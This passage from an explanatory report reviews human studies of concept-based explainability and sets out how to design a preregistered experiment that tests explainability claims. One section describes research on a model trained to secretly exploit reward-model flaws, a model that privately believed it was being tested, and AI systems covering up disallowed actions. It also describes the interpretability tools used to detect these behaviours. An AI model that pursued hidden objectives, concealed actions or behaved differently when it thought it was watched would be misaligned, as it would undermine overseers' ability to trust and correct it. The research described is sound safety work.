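Concept bottlenecks offer the most direct help because people can correct a wrong concept value, as in the earlier example of the radiologist and the bone spur. Koh and colleagues tested such corrections in 2020 without radiologists. A program replaced the model's concept values with the true ones from the dataset, and accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary model.

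Most later experiments also simulate the corrections, sometimes under the heading "human intervention". *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) states that its corrections are simulated, and reports that accuracy rises steadily as a program corrects more groups of concepts. The CaBM model mentioned earlier, from *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), classifies each photograph from a caption. In the test, a program added the top-ranked concept for the photograph's true class to the caption, and accuracy on the 20 most frequently misclassified classes rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. But a person would have to know the true class to choose that concept, and so wouldn't need the model.

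*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a control in which a program strengthened every concept that the dataset listed as present, then did the same with the labels shuffled among the concepts. The benefit depended on the labels matching the right concepts, so it didn't come merely from strengthening a certain number of values.

Simulated corrections show that a model can use accurate concept values, but not that people will notice a wrong value or know the right one. The bird photographs used in many of these experiments make the task look especially easy. Koh and colleagues gave all training photographs of a species the same concept values, by majority vote, so a complete set of "true" values nearly identifies the species. These labels can also include features that aren't visible in the photograph, such as a striped breast on a bird photographed from behind.

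A correction also fixes only one case. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) points out that this could require a lot of repetitive work, and proposes storing people's corrections and reusing them on similar inputs.

### Corrections by people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested corrections with 705 people in total. In one, people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, they sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows.

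The researchers divided people into four groups. The first worked without the model, the second saw its prediction, the third also saw which concepts it had detected, and the fourth could also change those concepts and watch the prediction update. Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. The model classified eight of the ten correctly, so a person who always followed it would have scored 80%.

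| What people had | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Prediction | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Prediction and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Prediction and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

We calculated the three approximate figures from the others, and rounding could shift each by up to five points.

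Both groups that saw concepts did better than people working alone. But they scored only two to four points higher than people who saw just the prediction, and these differences weren't statistically significant. For emails, most of the improvement came from seeing the prediction.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The group as a whole changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, which suggests that they understood the feature's purpose. But they changed only 22% of the wrong concepts for emails and 33% for birds, whereas simulated corrections fix every mistake they target.

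Changing concepts was associated with higher accuracy only for birds. People were right about 88% of the birds for which they had changed a concept and 79% of the others. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. Among people who had changed at least one concept, accuracy on birds was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the prediction, a difference that was just statistically significant.

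Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks can improve on a bare prediction if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people interact with the model. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The analysis left out the least active third of one group but nobody from the other, so the people who remained in the first group may have been more motivated. The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails. That is a reasonable point, but effort may help more with birds, because anyone who looks carefully can check for a striped chest, while it is harder to settle whether an email has an "operational tone".

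Conditions in the bird experiment were also more favorable to concepts than they would be in most real applications, because the researchers picked photographs in which all six concepts were clearly visible and checked the labels by hand.

Experts haven't clearly benefited either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed skin conditions from ten images. They could see a model's prediction and adjust its 22 concepts with sliders. Seven of them made 93 changes in total, only 14 of which altered the model's prediction. Those seven were right 78.6% of the time, and the other five were right 78.0% of the time.

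The experts' changes usually maintained or improved the accuracy of the concept values, but mostly didn't improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weights the concepts differently than people would. If so, a doctor may correct a medically important feature that has little effect on the model's diagnosis. The study is too small to rule out a benefit, and it had no comparison group without concepts.

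In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Players who saw these concepts chose the best move more often than players who saw only the advice:

| Model | Advice only | Advice and concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 84.6% | 91.0% |
| Less accurate | 78.1% | 81.4% |

The combined difference was barely statistically significant, with 13 people in each group. Players who changed concepts didn't do significantly better than those who changed none.

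Two other studies that Furby and colleagues describe had better results. In one, people edited concept values in a system that recommends text documents, and the accuracy of its recommendations improved by 20 to 47%. This task suits corrections because people know better than the system which documents they want. In the other, people removed concepts from an image model whose training data differed from the data it had to classify. This improved the model more than removing concepts at random, and almost as much as retraining it. Removing a concept also affects every later input, so one correction can improve many predictions.

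### Following a model when it is wrong

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide it, because a model that is usually right helps people on most items and misleads them on the rest.

The bird experiment may be an example. On the birds that the model got wrong, people working alone were right roughly 69% of the time, compared with about 55% for people who saw the model's prediction and about 50% for those who also saw fixed concepts. These differences weren't statistically significant, since each person saw only two such birds. But they are consistent with people following the model more often, which would have helped them on the eight birds it got right and hurt them on the other two.

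The result was different for emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its prediction, a barely significant difference. Concepts can therefore help people resist a bad prediction, perhaps because a reader who sees "time pressure" marked as present can check the email for it. Together, the two experiments don't support a general claim that concept explanations cause or prevent over-reliance.

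Furby and colleagues found over-reliance among their dermatology experts. When the experts left an image's concepts alone, they agreed with the model's first diagnosis 82% of the time, although the model was right about only 70% of the images. When they changed concepts, they agreed 66% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that changing concepts helps people trust the model the right amount. However, experts may have changed concepts mainly where they already disagreed with the model, which would produce the same pattern. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly choose which images come with sliders.

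People's own reports of being helped are weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues, whose LACOAT method finds concepts in text classifiers, had four annotators judge explanations of 50 predictions. Most annotators said the concepts helped them understand the prediction in 27 of the 28 cases where the classifier was right and 17 of the 22 where it was wrong. They mostly found ChatGPT's written summaries of the concepts helpful when the classifier was right and unhelpful when it was wrong. When the classifier was wrong, ChatGPT usually wrote that the concept and the text were unrelated. Most annotators found this a hindrance, though it could have warned them of a mistake. The study did not measure whether the annotators caught more mistakes with the explanations.

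### Do people recognise a faulty concept?

To find a model's faults, people have to know what makes a concept good. A model that represents "person on the tracks" is more general than one that represents "person walking on the tracks", and will better handle a person standing there. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people distinguish such a generalisation from a mistake.

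Thirty-three people evaluated what they took to be an AI system that judged whether railway scenes were dangerous. In fact, Müller had prepared all its outputs by hand. For each scene, people saw the verdict and a concept in the form of five image snippets, then rated from 0 to 100 how well the system had done its job. If the scene showed someone walking on the tracks, the snippets could show:

| Type of concept | What the snippets showed | Average rating |
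|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Generalisation | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong relation | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothing | 31.9 |

The ratings are averages over six kinds of scene. People noticed when a concept ignored the tracks, which matter most for danger. But they rated generalisations lower than precise matches, and no higher than concepts that consistently showed the wrong action. Müller doubts that people spontaneously recognise generalisations.

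People may instead have seen the difference but not thought it mattered, since standing on the tracks is dangerous too. When asked to name the concepts, they mentioned the tracks or the person's position relative to them in over 90% of cases for both types, but the action in only about 36%. A name such as "person on tracks" correctly describes both types. The experiment also used pictures, and a written label might have made a generalisation easier to recognise.

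*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) used a clearer fault. The snippets sometimes all had the same background as the scene, which would mean the system was relying on something irrelevant to danger. An instruction video had warned the 59 participants that concepts too similar to the scene raise doubts about whether the system would work elsewhere. They still gave an average rating of 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, which was not a significant difference. Two thirds showed no clear preference, 14 people preferred the same background, and five preferred a varied one.

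Müller and Klausing note that in earlier studies concept explanations did help people find faults, such as a model's reliance on watermarks in medical images. A watermark is easy to show by itself. In the railway scenes, people had to notice that a background kept recurring while the person, the action and the distance varied, and then decide that this was bad. Concept explanations may therefore work best for faults that a person would recognise at once. The ratings don't show how well people would have done if asked directly to look for faults.

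### Sparse autoencoders in practical tasks

Most practical tests of concepts in language models have compared tools rather than people. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported one such test, in which tools had to detect from a model's hidden states whether a user was asking for something harmful. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders had found the model's real concepts, a detector built from a few of those concepts should ignore superficial patterns and work well on new kinds of request.

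The researchers trained detectors for harmful requests on about 4,000 prompts for Gemma 2 9B. Some prompts disguised a harmful request, for instance as role-play, while others made one harmless, for instance by asking only how many words it contained. They then tested the detectors on different datasets that used different tricks. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the test, with an AUROC above 0.999. A detector based on a single autoencoder direction was much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. One that combined about 20 directions fitted the training data but did worse than the probe on the new prompts, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

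Part of the problem was that the autoencoder failed to copy some information. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's copies of the hidden states lost about 0.05 AUROC on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap between its directions and the probe.

Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts and that the autoencoder may have learned the relevant concepts badly. They regard one negative result as weak evidence, but other groups' results also influenced their decision to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. One was the AxBench comparison, in which prompting steered models better than autoencoders did. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that by December 2025 the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to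 working directly on practical problems and measuring progress on them.

These results weaken the argument that autoencoder concepts must be useful because they capture what the model itself uses. They don't show that people learn nothing from the concepts, since a detector doesn't have to be understandable.

Concepts built into a model may be more practical. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that controlling Steerling-8B's concepts reduced the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful response from 80% to 29%. Training a LLaMA model on 10,000 corrective examples had a smaller effect. The developers either suppressed concepts that were active in harmful responses or copied the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model's response to a new prompt.

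The second method needs no explanation of why the response was harmful, because it would turn almost any response into a refusal. The announcement doesn't report how often the controlled model still answered harmless questions, or compare concept control with instructing the model to refuse. The developers also got this result with their own tool, so it doesn't show whether other people could use the concepts to diagnose and fix a fault.

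### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Defenders of sparse autoencoders reply that detection is the wrong test, because a probe can find only what somebody has already thought to label, while an autoencoder might reveal something nobody suspected.

Smith and colleagues found that one of the autoencoder directions that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before they trained their detectors, so the linear probe's excellent results partly depended on what they had learned from the autoencoder.

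But simpler tools may find the same things. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also used autoencoders to find misleading patterns and poor data, then got similar results without autoencoders. According to Smith and colleagues, one way was to read the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. An autoencoder may still be more convenient, but that is a smaller advantage than finding something other methods would miss.

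*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, is the best-known test of discovery in a language model. They trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted reward models would score highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The training documents described supposed flaws in these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and the model learned to exploit them. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

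Three teams discovered the hidden objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, failed. This shows that people with enough access can find a hidden objective, and that autoencoder directions can be part of a successful search. How much the autoencoders added is unclear, because the successful teams also had training documents that described the very flaws the model was exploiting. Measuring that would require giving every team the same data and access to the model, but giving autoencoders to only some of them.

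A newer tool depends less on training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of directions with free text. One language model turns a hidden state into a written description, and a second turns the description back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so the description has to preserve information about the original state.

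Researchers at Anthropic used this tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers supported this finding with independent methods. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those with the baseline tools. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which is evidence that reading hidden states can do more than speed up a search through documents.

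However, the investigators in that benchmark were AI agents, so it has the same limitation as the simulators discussed earlier. The descriptions are also harder to check than a fixed set of concepts. Training rewards an accurate copy of the hidden state but doesn't directly reward a true or readable description. As with leakage, the second model might recover information from details of the wording that mean something else, or nothing, to a human reader.

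Anthropic's interpretability team has since made this kind of work a priority. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was moving away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work and towards safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so their output may reveal less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's hidden states directly. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have misbehaved in notable ways, including trying to cover up disallowed actions, and investigating such cases often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

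## How to design a test of an explainability claim

Developers rarely test with people whether a model is explainable. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and found that only 128 (0.7%) included a study with people. Their keyword search may have missed some of these studies. A developer could use one experiment with about 1,200 people to test whether a concept-based language model is easier for people to explain than an ordinary one of equal ability.

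### Two models, with and without explanations

The simplest test would give one group the concept model with its explanations, give another group the ordinary model with its explanations, and compare how well they do. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) reports a comparison of this kind, in which people needed an average of 8.00 steps to complete a task with a model trained to be easier to explain and 11.45 steps with a normally trained one. Those averages don't show whether the explanations were better or the first model was easier to work with.

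To separate these possibilities, each model also needs a group that sees no explanations. The main result is then

difference in gains = gain for the concept model − gain for the ordinary model

where each gain is how much explanations raise people's accuracy. Statisticians call this difference an *interaction*.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a similar design in their apartment experiments, but they mostly chose apartments for which both models predicted the same rounded price, so that only the presentation varied. That would be too restrictive for comparing two language models, because it would exclude every input on which they behave differently. It is better to keep those inputs and use the groups without explanations to measure how predictable each model is by itself.

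### The models, the task and the people

Suppose both models read a film's description and answer "yes" or "no" when asked if the film is appropriate for a ten-year-old. The correct answers come from a film board's age ratings. One-word answers suit explanations that cover one token at a time, like Steerling-8B's.

The two models should have the same layers and training data, but only one should have a concept module. They should also be about equally accurate on this task and answer "yes" about equally often. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a language model's output can vary between runs, so the researchers should record the more probable answer instead of drawing one at random.

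Parents are suitable participants because they might use such a model. The researchers should randomly assign each parent to one model and one kind of explanation, since people can't forget an explanation before they try the next condition. The researchers should also ask about technical background, which can change how people respond to explanations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 user studies and, in 70% of those aimed at laypeople, found no sign that participants' technical background had been checked.

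Each parent studies 20 films with the model's answers and makes 20 predictions, alternating between the two in blocks so that there is less to remember at once. Each explanation lists the five concepts or words that contributed most to the answer, so neither model has the advantage of a longer explanation.

### New films, edited films and mistakes

Ten of the 20 questions are about new films, and parents answer them without seeing explanations. The other ten are about edited films. For these, parents see the original description, the model's answer and, if their group gets one, the explanation. They then predict the model's answer for the edited version, as in the earlier example of the film without its fight scenes.

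Editing the input can show that a plausible explanation doesn't describe what the model does. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and justified this by the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

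The kind of edit can change the result. In the test from *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* described earlier, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to edited yes-or-no questions. Seeing GPT-4's written reasons raised their accuracy by six percentage points when the edit added background facts, and lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the edited question. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions of each type, but they show how a developer could get a better result by choosing convenient edits.

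The researchers should therefore write the rules for editing before they see any explanations. Mayne and colleagues warn against changing only one thing at a time, which can't show how concepts combine, and against random edits that produce unnatural inputs. They used pairs of real examples that differed in at most two features. The researchers could look for pairs of real films with similar descriptions, or change one or two plot elements and have someone check that the result still makes sense. Some edits should change details that the labels don't mention, such as the main character's gender, to test for leakage. Half of the edits should change the model's answer, so that parents who always repeat the original answer score 50%.

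The new films should include extra examples of each model's mistakes, because if each model gets 90% of films right, ten random films would include only about one that it gets wrong. The researchers could choose three films that both models get right, three that both get wrong, two that only the concept model gets wrong and two that only the ordinary model gets wrong. Each model then gets five of the ten wrong, and both sets of parents see the same films.

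Using equal numbers of the model's correct answers and mistakes makes the test more sensitive to what is peculiar to each model, but the score no longer represents everyday use. Suppose parents without explanations correctly predict the model's answer for 84% of the films it gets right and 40% of the films it gets wrong, and explanations raise the 40% to 56%. The test score rises from 62% to 70%. In everyday use, where the model is right about 90% of films, parents' accuracy would rise only from 79.6% to 81.2%. The researchers should report both results.

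The main outcome is the share of all 20 predictions that match the model's answers. Confidence would be a poor substitute, because in the study of GPT-4's written reasons, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. If the developer also claims that explanations help parents choose films, the experiment needs a separate part in which parents decide whether to follow the model's advice.

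### What each comparison group rules out

Two groups study the ordinary model, one without explanations and one with token attributions. The other six study the concept model. One of these sees its concept explanations, and each of the remaining five tests a different reason why that group might do well:

| What people see with the concept model's answers | What the comparison can rule out |
|---|---|
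| No explanation | People could predict the model just as well without help |
| Token attributions | The model is easy to explain by any method |
| The model's own written reasons | A cheaper explanation works as well |
| Concept explanations with shuffled labels | The numbers or the extra attention helped, rather than the labels |
| A sentence that names the answer | Any text that looks like an explanation would have helped |

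For the shuffled labels, the researchers keep the numbers but swap the names, so "friendship" might appear where "violence" belongs. False labels can mislead people, so the group shown real labels has to outperform the group shown no explanation as well as this one. The last row adapts the class-name baseline from the simulator experiments, with an explanation such as "The model said no because it judged the film unsuitable."

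*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) supports including such placebos. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each case, one group received informative explanations, another received placebo explanations with no new information, and a third received none. On a later test without explanations, the first group made smaller errors than the placebo group, which did no better than the group that had received none. But people rated the informative and placebo explanations as equally satisfying.

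*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), which describes a similar study with chess puzzles by the same researchers, argues that comparing explanations only with no explanation is inadequate. One placebo in the study was "This move is the most advantageous", shown to people who already knew that the computer recommended the move. The argument is strongest for satisfaction ratings, which placebos can raise. Placebos are less likely to raise prediction accuracy, but including them takes little effort and removes the doubt.

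Written reasons may be the hardest explanation to beat. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on tasks such as predicting heart disease from a patient's details. When other language models saw a model's written reason for one answer, their accuracy at predicting its answer to a similar case rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The effect on people may be smaller, as the two-point gain with GPT-4 suggests. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that asking a model for reasons can make its answers worse, so the researchers should record the answer before asking for the reason.

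A test should compare the concept-level model's explanations with the best explanations available for an ordinary model. If a pilot study shows that people learn more from the ordinary model's written reasons than from token attributions, the main experiment should use the written reasons. A developer who claims that built-in concepts are better than extracted ones would also need a group of participants who see concepts extracted from the ordinary model by a sparse autoencoder.

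### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose people without explanations are right 60% of the time, and we want to be able to detect a rise to 66%. We accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, which is called the *power* of the test. Each group then has to give

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.66 × 0.34 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.06² ≈ 1,010 answers

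The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much right and wrong answers vary by chance.

Each person gives 20 answers, but these tell us less than 20 answers from different people would, because somebody who pays attention will tend to do better throughout. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of

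1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

and each group needs 1,010 × 1.95 / 20, or about 99 people. The correlation is an assumption that a pilot study should check. If it were 0.10, each group would need 147 people.

A difference in gains is harder to detect because it combines four averages instead of two, and each has its own random error. Detecting a six-point difference takes twice as many people per group, or 198. The four main groups therefore need 792 people. The other four groups are only for simple comparisons, so they need 99 people each, which brings the total to 1,188.

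That is a lot for this field. According to *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), experiments that assign each layperson to a single condition recruit about 350 people on average. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the quantitative studies in their review didn't report a power analysis. By the formula above, a test with about 60 answers per group, like ECO-Concept's, would need a rise from 60% to about 83% to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

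Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they find. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A study of 100 people has a better than 80% chance of detecting the preference, but a study of 25 has only about a 30% chance. The smaller study reaches significance only when its sample happens to show an unusually strong preference, so its significant results overestimate the true preference.

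The formula also leaves out differences between films. If everyone answered questions about the same 20 films, the result might depend on which films were chosen. Arora and colleagues divided participants into five cohorts with different test examples and allowed for differences between cohorts in their analysis. The film experiment should do the same, with each cohort spread evenly across all the groups.

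### A result that is easy to misread

Suppose the experiment produces these results in the four main groups:

| | Without explanations | With explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept model | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| Ordinary model, token attributions | 66% | 71% | 5 points |

The developer could truthfully advertise that concept explanations produced a 60% larger gain. With 198 people per group and the same correlation as before, we can calculate 95% confidence intervals to see what the figures support:

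| Claim | Difference in points (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept explanations help people predict the concept model | 8 (5 to 11) | Yes |
| Token attributions help people predict the ordinary model | 5 (2 to 8) | Yes |
| The concept model gains more from its explanations | 3 (−1 to 7) | Unclear |
| People predict the concept model better when both models come with explanations | −1 (−4 to 2) | No |
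| People predict the concept model better without explanations | −4 (−7 to −1) | No, the reverse |

The concept explanations mostly made up for the concept model being harder to predict without them, so predictability is no reason to choose that model over the other.

The lower starting point also left more room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

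normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This gives 8 / 38 = 21% for the concept model and 5 / 34 = 15% for the ordinary one. The concept model is still ahead, but by a smaller ratio than 8 to 5.

The four figures also don't show that concepts are better explanations than token attributions, because both the model and the kind of explanation differ. The group that sees token attributions for the concept model can help separate these two effects. If its accuracy were also 70%, the concepts would have no advantage over token attributions.

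A real advantage of three points might still matter to some users, but a study would need roughly 3,000 people in the four main groups alone to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Deciding in advance what would count

Before collecting data, the researchers should *preregister* the experiment by publishing or depositing a time-stamped plan. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes a typical form, with fields for the hypothesis, the outcome and how to measure it, the groups, the analysis, the rules for excluding people and the sample size. Fixing the sample size prevents researchers from continuing to collect data until they get the result they want. Exclusion rules should apply equally to every group, which they did not in the bird experiment described earlier.

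The plan should also state the smallest advantage the developer considers worth claiming. If this is six points, the rules could be:

| Result | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Concept explanations clearly beat no explanation, shuffled labels and the named answer; the interval for the difference in gains lies above zero; and final accuracy is at least as high for the concept model | Confirms it |
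| Concept explanations help, but not clearly more than shuffled labels or the named answer | Weakens it, because the labels may not be responsible |
| The concept model has a clearly larger gain but lower final accuracy | Weakens it, because the ordinary model is still easier to predict |
| The interval for the difference in gains lies entirely below six points | Refutes an advantage of the promised size |
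| The interval for the difference in gains includes both zero and six | Leaves it open |

With this sample size, the interval is about eight points wide. In the example above, it runs from −1 to 7, which would leave the claim open.

Confirmation requires several comparisons to all succeed, so the chance of confirming a true claim is lower than the 80% calculated for one comparison. Card and colleagues recommend estimating power by simulation. The researchers would choose plausible values for the effects and for the variation between people and films, generate thousands of artificial datasets, and apply all the rules to each. The share of datasets that confirm the claim is an estimate of the whole experiment's power. If the estimate is too low, the researchers need more people.

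Researchers who preregister a study can still follow up surprises. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't predicted that seeing the model's calculation would make people worse at correcting its mistakes. After their first experiment, they registered that prediction and confirmed it with 750 new people.

A developer testing its own product has a reason not to publish a disappointing result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues recommend *registered reports*, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. They acknowledge that a dishonest researcher could still register a study after running it. That would be harder if an outside group recruited the participants and held the data.

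### Cost, expertise and new models

A company that can train a language model can afford to pay the participants. Arora and colleagues paid $20 for a 90-minute session and spent about $4,000 in total. At the same hourly rate, half-hour sessions with 1,188 people would cost about $8,000, plus bonuses and fees. Free software can reduce the work of building the study. *WebXAII* (2025) describes an open-source tool for running such experiments online, and *OpenHEXAI* (2024) describes another that also helps estimate the sample size and cost.

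Building the matched ordinary model may cost far more than paying the participants. Guide Labs could reuse one of the matched pairs described earlier if both models can do the task. Otherwise, a developer could start with a smaller pair, though the result might not hold for the full-sized model.

A more serious objection is that parents judging films may tell us little about auditors or doctors, who know more about their subject and may have more patience with a long explanation. The experiment should therefore recruit the people named in the claim, and if there are too few of them, each can answer more questions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* warns against testing explanations of loan decisions only on computer science students when the explanations are for bank customers. Peters and Carman found that 68% of the papers in their review drew conclusions about people in general. A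 developer who has tested only parents should claim only that the explanations helped parents.

The developer may release a new model before the results are ready. The results would still show whether the original claim was true, but they may not apply to the new model, whose labels could be better or worse. Repeating the four main groups would take much less work than the first experiment because the films, editing rules, software and analysis can all be reused. Repeating them with several pairs of models would also help test whether concept models in general are easier to explain. An experiment with one concept model and one ordinary model can't show that, however many parents take part.
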